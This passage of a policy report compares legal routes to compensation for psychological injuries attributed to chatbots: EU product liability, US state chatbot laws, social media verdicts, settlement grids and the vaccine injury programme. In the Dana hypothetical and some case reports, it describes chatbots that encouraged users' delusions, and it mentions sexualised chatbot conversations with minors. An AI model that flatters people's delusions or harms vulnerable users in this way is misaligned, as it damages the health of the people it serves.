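A company's main defence is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. What the company itself knew doesn't matter. The figures OpenAI published in October 2025, which help American claimants show that delusions were foreseeable, would weaken this defence too. A company can usually also escape liability by proving that the defect arose after the product went on sale, but the directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update that the company controls.

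Courts can reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. If a friend had urged Dana to stop taking her medication, the company would still owe her the full amount. A company can't use its contract to limit what it owes, so OpenAI's cap of $100 or a year's fees would not bind a European claimant.

A claimant has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product restarts this second time limit.

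The directive does not apply to products already on the market before its starting date, and it is unclear when a chatbot goes on the market. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but its model changes every few months. If every new model is a new product, almost every chatbot in Europe will be under the new rules within a year. If a new model is only an update, the new rules apply once the product has been substantially modified. Unless other safety laws set a different threshold, that means a change that the company did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that alters or increases the danger. On that reading, an update that made a chatbot safer could leave it under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software.

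### Which countries are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to change their laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and that 12 others had published drafts. Seven more had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress.

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), the law takes effect on 9 December and is the country's first thorough reform in this area since 1989. Sweden will probably be slightly late. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027.

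If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. A claimant who loses out because of the delay may also be able to sue the state, but neither route is much help to someone who needs money for hospital bills.

Countries can make the rules on defective products stricter or looser only where the directive allows it. Finland, for example, will let claimants win even if nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use milder wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, which a court might find incompatible with the directive.

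The directive lets countries compensate people outside the liability system. Some already pay for injuries from medicines that were not defective. A country can also set up a fund, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who have nobody left to sue because the company is insolvent. So a European country could add a no-fault fund for chatbot injuries without new EU legislation.

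### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have changed the proof needed in ordinary negligence claims. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. It would also have let courts presume that a company's carelessness led to what its AI system did or failed to do. To get the presumption, a claimant would have had to show that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, that this probably influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage.

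This would have helped chatbot users less than its name suggests. Most general assistants and companions aren't high-risk systems under EU law, so the disclosure rule would not have covered them. Courts could have applied the presumption to these systems only if they considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The presumption also covered only the link between the company's carelessness and the chatbot's words. Dana would still have had to prove that the words made her ill, which is the hardest part of her case.

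The proposal would have mattered more to people whose claims fall outside the Product Liability Directive. Negligence law in some countries compensates financial loss or violations of rights even if the claimant has no diagnosed illness. The proposal would also have applied to businesses that use someone else's AI system, such as a clinic that gives its patients a chatbot.

Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the existing AI Act was enough. The debate has focused largely on AI agents that break into computer systems, so a new proposal might do little about psychological harm.

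### American rights to sue

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. A general assistant with a memory might qualify. The law has three main requirements:

- Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise.
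- They must have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service.
- If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit content.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because an operator broke these rules can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If they win, the operator also pays their reasonable legal fees. That could make a modest claim worthwhile for a lawyer who would not take it for a 40% share of the award.

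Under California's SB 243, a claimant must prove that the operator broke one of the law's rules and that this injured her, but not that the chatbot was defective. The law has few rules, and none covers delusions. If Dana's chatbot had identified itself as an AI and the company had a suicide procedure, she would have no claim under SB 243, however much the chatbot encouraged her beliefs. She could still sue for negligence or a defect, because the law adds to existing remedies. Another Californian law, AB 316, stops a company from defending such a claim by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

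Other states have taken different approaches. JCOTS counted nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Ten of those laws have special provisions for minors, partly because a White House order discouraged states from burdening AI companies but made an exception for child safety. Adults therefore tend to get less protection.

Oregon's new law, like California's, lets injured people sue for $1,000 per violation. Washington relies on its Consumer Protection Act, which lets people sue only for injury to their "business or property". The state's supreme court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that the costs of a personal injury don't count, so Dana could not recover her hospital bills that way. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but an injured New Yorker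 could still use a violation as evidence of negligence.

The Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay want to go much further, and have drafted a model law for states to adopt. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would legally classify chatbots as products and hold a provider liable for any injury it caused a user through its chatbot, even if it took all reasonable care.

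That wording does not mention a defect, so if courts took it literally, Dana would have to prove only that the chatbot caused her illness. Even the European directive requires a defect. However, the bill's section on lawsuits lets users sue for violations of the privacy and disclosure rules and doesn't mention this broader liability. A court would have to decide whether Dana could sue under the broader liability alone or would need an ordinary product liability claim.

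Winters and colleagues also propose giving users the right to download their chat logs in a readable format. This modest rule would let someone consult a doctor and a lawyer before deciding whether to sue.

The main federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the federal attorney general sue developers for harm, including psychological harm, caused by defective designs or inadequate warnings. It would also stop companies from using their terms to waive users' rights. Claimants would still have to prove causation. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both pass it first.

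### A fixed sum or the actual loss

Statutory damages, which are payments fixed by law, suit wrongs that are real but hard to value in money. Nobody can say how much a person should receive for being misled about whether a companion chatbot was human. If the law sets the amount at $1,000, the parties don't need to pay experts to argue about it.

A fixed sum does much less for a serious injury. Suppose a company omits a required notice for a million users, and the omission contributes to ten illnesses that cost $150,000 each. Paying for actual losses would cost the company $1.5 million, all of it for the people who fell ill. Paying every user $1,000 would cost $1 billion, and those ten people would get $10,000 between them. California and the model bill avoid underpaying them by awarding whichever amount is greater, but someone like Dana still has to prove her losses and their cause to get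 more than the fixed sum.

The total also depends on what counts as one violation. A 15-year-old might talk to a chatbot for six hours a night over ten weeks and never get the reminders that California requires every three hours. If each missing reminder is a violation, two a night for 70 nights makes 140 violations, worth $140,000. If the company's failure to build a reminder is a single violation, the total is $1,000. Winters and colleagues cap the fixed award for all violations of their notice rules at $5,000, but allow $5,000 for each violation of their privacy rules.

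Illinois's biometric privacy law allowed damages of $1,000 or more per violation. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that the fast-food chain White Castle broke the law every time it scanned an employee's fingerprint without proper consent. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

### China and the United Kingdom

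China has so far treated chatbots more as services than as products. In a case that became public in January 2026, a user sued over wrong information that an AI app had given about a college. The app had also generated a promise of compensation if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company and that generative AI was a service, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault and rejected the claim.

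A Chinese user with a psychological injury would therefore probably have to prove carelessness. Specific safety rules would make that easier. In December 2025 the Chinese internet regulator proposed requiring a human to take over a conversation with a humanlike AI when the user expresses an intention to die by suicide. If a company ignored such a rule, a claimant would have good evidence of fault, though proving causation would be as hard as it is elsewhere.

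The United Kingdom has not changed its law. Product liability in Great Britain still rests on a 1987 statute based on the old European directive. The Law Commission is reviewing that law but doesn't appear to have made final recommendations. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the new directive even though it is outside the EU. Users there could soon have a clearer claim than users in Great Britain.

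### Objections

Companies and some free-speech advocates worry that making claims easier to prove would make chatbots worse. A company that fears lawsuits might end every emotional conversation with a hotline number, including the kind that some users in Mental Health UK's poll said had helped them avoid a crisis.

The concern is reasonable because liability makes a company pay for the harm its chatbot causes without crediting it for the harm it prevents. Suppose a chatbot with a million users prevents 30 illnesses as costly as Dana's in a year and causes ten. The company would owe $1.5 million for the ten and receive nothing for preventing the 30, which would have cost $4.5 million. It might shut down a service that does more good than harm. The objection is strongest against the model bill, which imposes liability without a defect. Under the European directive, or California's test that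 weighs a design's risks against its benefits, the company could argue that its chatbot was reasonably safe.

But $1.5 million is $1.50 per user per year, which most companies could recover through subscriptions or advertising. A company that still preferred to leave would probably have a much worse safety record or very few users. Small developers are a harder case because one claim could bankrupt them, and insurance may matter more to them than the liability rule.

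Another objection is that fixed payments attract lawsuits on behalf of people who have lost nothing, as has happened under the Illinois law. In federal courts, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) requires each claimant to have suffered concrete harm, even if a statute provides for payment without it. State courts can be more permissive, and the model bill is designed to use this by declaring that every violation of its privacy or notice rules is an injury. Limiting each person to one modest payment would remove most of the problem while keeping some incentive to follow the rules. The European directive avoids the problem because it allows compensation only for damage.

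Presumptions work partly by resolving doubt in the claimant's favour, so some companies will also pay people who would have fallen ill anyway. That seems acceptable if the company holds the best evidence and could have studied the risk. It is less acceptable if the company has disclosed everything and the science is still uncertain, because the presumption then penalises the company for not knowing something that nobody knows.

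### Dana's claim in Germany

Suppose Dana lives in Munich and uses a chatbot released in January 2027. Her hospital diagnosis meets the directive's requirement for medically recognised damage. With her saved chat logs and her psychiatrist's support, she can probably show that her claim is plausible and get the company's test results.

The tests show that this model went along with delusional users far more often than its rivals. That alone doesn't prove a defect, but a judge might well find one likely because so many people confide in chatbots. Causation is still the hardest part to prove. If the logs show that the chatbot developed her beliefs while she was sleeping and working normally, the judge could find causation likely and presume it. The company would then have to prove that the defect did not cause her episode, and pointing out that people with bipolar disorder have episodes anyway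 might not be enough. If her first messages already described the secret mission, she would probably lose, as she would in California.

If she won, she would get less money than in America. Her public health insurer has paid the $60,000 for treatment, and her employer and insurer have replaced most of her wages, so she might have lost only $10,000 in wages. German awards for suffering are low by American standards, and $15,000 for hers would be generous. If the judge reduced the total by 20% for her own fault, she would get $20,000. If she lost, she would normally have to pay the court costs and part of the company's legal costs, which could come to several thousand dollars.

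Dana's insurer has more at stake. Under the directive, an insurer that has taken over an injured person's rights can sue in its own name. A large German health insurer has the records of millions of patients. It could search them for other members admitted with similar delusions after using the same chatbot, and bring their claims with much better evidence than Dana could collect alone.

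## What verdicts and mass settlements pay, and to whom

No jury appears to have awarded damages for psychological harm from a chatbot, but one has for harm from social media. The social media plaintiffs say that an app's design made them ill over years of use, and the companies blame family trouble and other causes. So far these cases have produced one verdict for a young woman, several confidential settlements with other young people, and about $12 billion in guaranteed payments to state governments.

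### The verdict for K.G.M.

K.G.M., known in court as Kaley, was 20 when a Los Angeles jury heard her case against Google's YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters caused compulsive use that worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance). Suing over these features rather than other users' posts helped them get past Section 230. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial.

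Her evidence on causation came largely from her history. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, constantly compared herself with other people, and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. Her lawyers also showed the jury internal documents about Meta's efforts to attract children under its minimum age of 13. These are evidence of what Meta knew and wanted, but they don't show why Kaley became ill.

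The companies pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a factor. Yuan (2026) reports in *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* that they also blamed her family's divorce and her difficulties at school.

The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. After nine days of deliberation in March 2026, jurors found that it was, by a vote of 10 to 2. California requires nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case, so two more dissenters would have left her without a verdict.

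The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages. It awarded another $3 million, split the same way. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

Both companies asked the judge for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). She refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed about a week later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). K.G.M.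 will probably not be paid until the appeals end. California adds 10% interest a year to most unpaid judgments, so each year of delay would cost the companies about $600,000 if they lose the appeals.

This case offers chatbot claimants some encouragement, because the companies lost even though they told the jury that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. But appeal judges are often stricter than jurors about evidence of causation, and K.G.M.'s years of use as a child probably moved the jury more than a 24-year-old's ten weeks of use would.

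K.G.M.'s award is a poor guide to what Dana might receive. California doesn't cap awards for suffering in cases like these, so a jury can choose almost any figure it thinks reasonable. Another jury that believed K.G.M. just as fully might have awarded $500,000. The $3 million in compensation is also 20 times Dana's estimated loss.

### The second Los Angeles trial

The next trial, scheduled for July, would have shown whether the K.G.M. verdict was unusual, but it never took place. The plaintiff settled with three of the companies and then dropped her remaining claim, against Meta (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*).

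The court then prepared to try two cases together, brought by S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that both blamed heavy use of social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. TikTok and YouTube settled weeks before the trial date. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, during jury selection. Meta also reached an agreement with S.J. Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on 2 November, and the terms of all the settlements are secret.

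The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that settling the bellwether cases defeats their purpose, because nobody learns how juries would value the others. The California state group and a parallel federal group each have more than 3,000 pending cases, and their lawyers still have only one verdict to work from.

Multiplying that verdict by the number of cases gives a misleading total. At $6 million each, 3,000 cases would be worth $18 billion. If one case in ten were worth $3 million and the rest $50,000 each, the average would be $345,000 and the total about $1 billion. One trial can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, particularly when the parties decide which cases reach a jury.

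The secret payments would not reflect harm alone, even if someone published them. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation but are settling cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict. That fear therefore raises the price of a settlement, while a teenager's reluctance to discuss her eating disorder in court may lower it.

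### Payments to governments

The largest sums have gone to states. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won twice in 2026, first before a jury and then before a judge. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that the jury had to count the people under 18 in the state who used Meta's platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them if it had. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

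The state did not have to prove that any of the 75,000 became ill, and none of them receives a share of the penalty.

In the second phase, the judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance. He found that the state had a youth mental health crisis and that problematic social media use was one cause, along with others such as abuse, poverty and violence. Causation was easier to prove for a whole state than for one person, because the judge did not have to decide which teenagers' depression came from Instagram. He also mentioned testimony about sexualised conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors in his findings, though the case was mostly about social media.

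In August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million is for treating young people and the rest is for prevention, screening and other costs over five years. *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), compares the order to paying for an environmental clean-up. The money will go into a state-run fund and is not damages for anyone's injury. With the penalty, the total is $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice.

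A treatment fund reaches people who would never sue. The court's findings include Meta's count of about 195,000 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico, and an internal Meta study in which 18.3% of teenagers showed signs of problematic use in a given week. If that share holds in New Mexico, about 36,000 teenagers are affected, and $420 million is roughly $11,700 for each of them. That would pay for a lot of therapy, but it is less than 0.5% of the compensation the Los Angeles jury awarded K.G.M.

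Meta's settlement with other states followed on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST). *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge approved the main settlement the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

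Meta's settlement with state attorneys general is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that only about $12 billion of it is guaranteed. According to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), Meta pays the rest only if Google and TikTok each pay about $5.3 billion and adopt daily time limits, night-time blocks and age checks similar to Meta's. The states had been seeking roughly $200 billion.

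States have a lot of freedom over how to spend the money. Bansal and Hendrix list after-school programmes, digital wellness and youth mental health among the permitted uses. Hughes (2026) found in *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts* that most of the money will go to the states' consumer protection funds. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, earmarked for preventing or treating harm to young people from social media, though the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

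None of the settlement money compensates injured users. K.G.M. keeps her verdict, and the thousands of other plaintiffs, including individuals and school districts, can continue their lawsuits. JURIST notes that the settlement gives private individuals no right to sue if Meta breaks its terms.

| Outcome | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. verdict | $6 million, under appeal | K.G.M. and her lawyers |
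| S.J. and K.D.B. settlements | Secret | The two plaintiffs and their lawyers |
| New Mexico penalty | $375 million | The state |
| New Mexico nuisance order | $567 million | State-run programmes over five years |
| Meta's main settlement with states | About $12 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years | State and territorial governments |
| Texas settlement | More than $1 billion | The state |

The states' suits against OpenAI could end the same way.

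### How a mass settlement becomes a compensation scheme

When a company faces thousands of claims, neither it nor the plaintiffs' lawyers can usually afford to try them all. If enough test cases reach verdicts, the two sides can agree on rough values and negotiate one deal for everyone. The deal then works much like a public compensation scheme, with eligibility rules, a payment scale and an office that decides claims, except that the lawyers write the rules and the company pays.

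In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle tens of thousands of claims over the painkiller Vioxx, after juries had decided fewer than 20 cases, most of them in Merck's favour. To qualify, claimants needed proof of a heart attack or a certain kind of stroke, proof that they had received at least 30 pills, and evidence that they had taken the drug within 14 days before the injury. Those who qualified received points for factors such as age, severity and length of use, and lost points for other risks such as smoking. The value of a point depended on the total number awarded to all claimants.

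The gates replace the argument about specific causation. A smoker who took Vioxx for two months doesn't have to prove that the drug caused his heart attack, but he receives less money because smoking is another likely cause.

Both sides usually hire a claims administrator, a company that checks medical records, calculates payments, and handles appeals and repayment claims from health insurers. Lawyers take their fee from each payment, and part of that fee goes to the lawyers who did the work common to all the cases. Judges can cap the total fee, as the Vioxx judge did at 32%.

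In return for payment, each claimant signs a release giving up the right to sue over the product. A company wants nearly everyone to sign, because the people who refuse may have the strongest cases. Merck could cancel its deal unless at least 85% of eligible claimants joined. Under the agreement, participating lawyers also had to recommend it to every eligible client and try to withdraw from representing those who refused. This put heavy pressure on clients who preferred to go to trial.

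A class action is another way to make a settlement binding, and it covers everyone in a defined group except those who opt out in time. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and illnesses differed so much and some did not yet know they were ill. A class settlement for chatbot users would probably face the same objection.

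### The NFL concussion settlement

The National Football League's settlement with retired players uses a grid that sets payments by diagnosis. Players began suing in 2011, saying that the league had hidden the risk of brain damage from repeated blows to the head. A first proposal in 2013 capped the total at $765 million. Judge Anita Brody doubted that this would be enough for about 20,000 retired players, and the league agreed to remove the cap on injury payments. She approved the settlement in 2015, and payments began in 2017, after appeals. The settlement will run for 65 years.

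A player needs a listed diagnosis to be paid, and the amount depends on his age at diagnosis. He doesn't have to prove that football caused his illness, or even that he ever had a concussion.

| Diagnosis | Under 45 | 55–59 | 65–69 | 80 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS (a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement) | $5 million | $3.5 million | $2.5 million | $300,000 |
| Parkinson's disease | $3.5 million | $1.3 million | $760,000 | $50,000 |
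| Alzheimer's disease | $3.5 million | $1.15 million | $620,000 | $50,000 |
| Moderate dementia | $3 million | $950,000 | $380,000 | $50,000 |
| Early dementia | $1.5 million | $475,000 | $190,000 | $25,000 |

The payments fall steeply with age because many people who never played football develop dementia in their eighties, but very few do in their forties. Younger men also lose more years of healthy life. In effect, the grid discounts each payment for the chance that the player would have become ill anyway, so no jury has to estimate that chance for each player.

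Suppose a player learns at 58 that he has early dementia, after three qualifying seasons. His award on the grid starts at $475,000. The full amount requires five seasons, so his three reduce it by 40%, to $285,000. If his own lawyer charges the maximum 22%, or $62,700, he keeps $222,300 before expenses and any repayment to health insurers. If he had a stroke before the diagnosis, the administrator would normally cut the $285,000 by a further 75%, to $71,250, unless he could show that the stroke was unrelated to his dementia.

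By early 2024 the programme had paid about $1.2 billion to roughly 1,600 players and families, an average of around $750,000. The serious disputes have mostly been about the grid's cutoffs.

The best-known American grid for brain injury left out most of the injuries that chatbot users allege, including depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts. Some players objected that the grid paid nothing for these symptoms, although researchers associate them with chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a brain disease that doctors can confirm only after death. Brody accepted that such symptoms are common in the general population and have many causes. An appeals court upheld the settlement in 2016.

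The grid paid up to $4 million for a death with CTE, but only if the player died before Brody approved the settlement. One reason for the cut-off was a concern that paying for future deaths might encourage suicide. Anyone designing a grid for chatbot deaths would face the same concern.

Another dispute was about race. Doctors judged a player's decline partly by comparing his test scores with those of similar people, and many used separate norms for Black and white players. Because the norms gave Black players a lower assumed starting score, a Black player had to score worse than a white player to qualify. Two former players sued in 2020. The league and the players' lawyers agreed to drop the racial norms in 2021, and the administrator had old tests rescored.

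The programme also defines dementia more strictly than many doctors do. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the programme had refused about 1,100 players whose doctors had diagnosed dementia. Claimants under a grid may not have to prove causation, but they can still face a long dispute over diagnosis.

### A grid for chatbot injuries

Chatbot claims would suit a settlement grid in some ways. Death certificates and hospital records can prove the gravest injuries, and chat logs are better evidence of exposure than most Vioxx patients had. An eligibility rule might require 50 hours of conversation in the month before the first symptoms.

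The difficulty is that people also develop these illnesses without a chatbot. Suppose 30 million Americans in their twenties use chatbots and three in 10,000 develop a first psychosis each year for unrelated reasons. That makes 9,000 cases a year. A grid that paid $100,000 for each would cost $900 million a year even if chatbots had caused none. Limiting payment to the heaviest 4% of users would reduce the eligible unrelated cases to about 360 a year and their cost to $36 million, but it would also exclude anyone harmed by a chatbot after fewer hours of use.

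Suicide claims fit a payment grid less well because most families' allegations are about what the chatbot wrote. A grid could pay more if the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help, but somebody would have to read and judge the conversations. If a psychologist charged $200 an hour and needed 20 hours, the review would cost $4,000 per claim, which is affordable for a death but hard to justify for a claim worth $10,000.

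A settlement would probably pay nothing for dependence or for grief over a lost AI companion, since the parties tend to exclude injuries they can't count or verify.

There are also too few cases at present for a grid. The San Francisco group had 33 on 1 December, and a mediator could value 33 claims one at a time, as presumably happened when Character.AI settled with five families. A grid makes sense for hundreds or thousands of claims, once there are a few verdicts to base their value on. New models would also complicate a grid, because a chatbot settlement would have to stop at some date or version, just as the NFL settlement covered men who had retired by July 2014, and people injured by the next model would have to start again.

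Suppose such a grid existed and paid $100,000 for a hospital admission with mania or psychosis, with a 50% reduction for people who had an earlier diagnosis. Dana would receive $50,000, or $39,000 after a 22% legal fee, and her health insurer might claim part of that. If she sued on her own, she would have perhaps a 20% chance of winning $120,000, which is worth $14,400 on average after a 40% legal fee and before expert fees. The grid would be the better deal for her, and probably the quicker one once it opened. But she would have to sign a release to get the money, and if the same chatbot contributed to another episode two years later, the company could argue that the release covered that claim too.

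## How vaccine injury programmes decide claims

Settlement grids are created only after thousands of people have sued a company over its past conduct, but a legislature can set up a permanent grid before most of the injuries happen. The US Congress did this for vaccines in 1986, when it created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). The VICP is an obvious American model for a chatbot scheme because it is a no-fault scheme for injuries whose cause is often uncertain.

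### The lawsuits of the 1980s

In the late 1970s and 1980s, sensational television programmes about injured children helped turn many American parents against vaccines, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing by the health policy research group KFF. Most of the fear concerned DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the US Supreme Court, families filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine, and the third estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales in damages.

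Congress feared that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to limit the liability of manufacturers and of the people who give the injections, while still compensating people injured by vaccines. The resulting law shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits and let injured people claim without proving fault or a defect.

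### From petition to decision

The injured person, or a parent or other representative, files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. The claim is against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the manufacturer takes no part. The petitioner must file within three years of the first symptom, and the effects must have lasted more than six months unless the injured person died or needed both a hospital stay and surgery.

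The scheme covers 16 types of vaccine, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has recommended for routine use in children or pregnant women. Anyone who receives one can claim, and most petitioners are now adults with complaints about flu vaccines. Adults filed 94% of petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, according to *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025).

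The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes the next steps. The petitioner submits complete medical records, and reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a division of HHS, check them against the medical criteria. Justice Department lawyers then file a report stating the government's position. If the government accepts causation, the case moves directly to deciding how much to pay.

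If it doesn't, a special master decides. Special masters work much like judges, but without a jury, and hear only vaccine cases. They can hold a hearing or decide from the documents. Either side can appeal, although the higher courts usually accept a special master's findings of fact.

### The injury table

The quickest way to prove causation is to match an entry in the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries for each vaccine and the time by which the first symptom must appear.

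| Vaccine | Injury | First symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Tetanus | Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | Within 4 hours |
| Most injected vaccines | Shoulder injury | Within 48 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) | Encephalopathy (a serious disturbance of the brain) | 5 to 15 days |
| Seasonal flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome (nerve damage that causes weakness) | 3 to 42 days |
| Rubella | Chronic arthritis | 7 to 42 days |

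If a petitioner's case matches an entry in the US Vaccine Injury Table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. The government can rebut this presumption by proving that something else more likely than not caused it.

The entries have detailed definitions that exclude many doubtful claims. For a shoulder injury, the petitioner must have had no earlier trouble with that shoulder, the pain and stiffness must be confined to it, and no other condition may explain them. Someone with old arthritis in the joint would therefore lose the presumption.

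HRSA acknowledges that HHS adds conditions to the Vaccine Injury Table for policy reasons as well as scientific ones. HHS added shoulder injuries in 2017. In January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, it issued a rule that would have removed them. Two months later, under President Biden, HHS (2021) proposed withdrawing that rule before it took effect, and shoulder injuries are still listed.

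### Injuries off the table

A person whose injury isn't listed, or whose symptoms started too late, has to prove causation. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set the test in *Althen v. Secretary of HHS* (2005). Margaret Althen's vision blurred about two weeks after a tetanus shot, and she turned out to have a central nervous system disease. The special master rejected her claim, partly because she had no published medical literature linking the vaccine to her illness. The appeals court held that the law does not require such literature and that close cases should be decided in the injured person's favour.

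Under *Althen*, a petitioner must show three things:

- a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury
- a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case
- a suitable interval between the vaccination and the first symptom

Suppose a man develops a nerve disease three weeks after a vaccination, and the programme does not list that disease for the vaccine he received. His expert might argue that the vaccine primed his immune system to attack a protein in his nerves that resembles part of the vaccine. His own doctors might have suspected the vaccine after ruling out an infection, and three weeks is about how long such a reaction would take.

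The Congressional Research Service considers this process much less demanding than a lawsuit, in which the claimant would also have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The claimant must still convince the special master that the vaccine more likely than not caused the disease, and the Federal Circuit has since held that a merely plausible theory is not enough.

### Awards and the right to sue

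A successful petitioner recovers medical costs that insurance has not paid, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. Neither amount has changed since 1986, as Warren (2026) and other lawmakers complained in a letter to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Adjusted for inflation, each would now be about $750,000.

The scheme also pays the petitioner's lawyer, usually even if the petition fails, provided it was brought in good faith and had a reasonable basis. Lawyers may not charge their clients anything extra. A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for the awards and fees. A combined vaccine counts as one dose for each disease it prevents, so the tax on MMR is $2.25.

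Injured people generally can't sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000 until they have gone through the scheme. They can then accept the award and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. They can also withdraw if the special master has not decided within 240 days. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions this way, mostly so that clients could sue Merck over its HPV vaccine, Gardasil.

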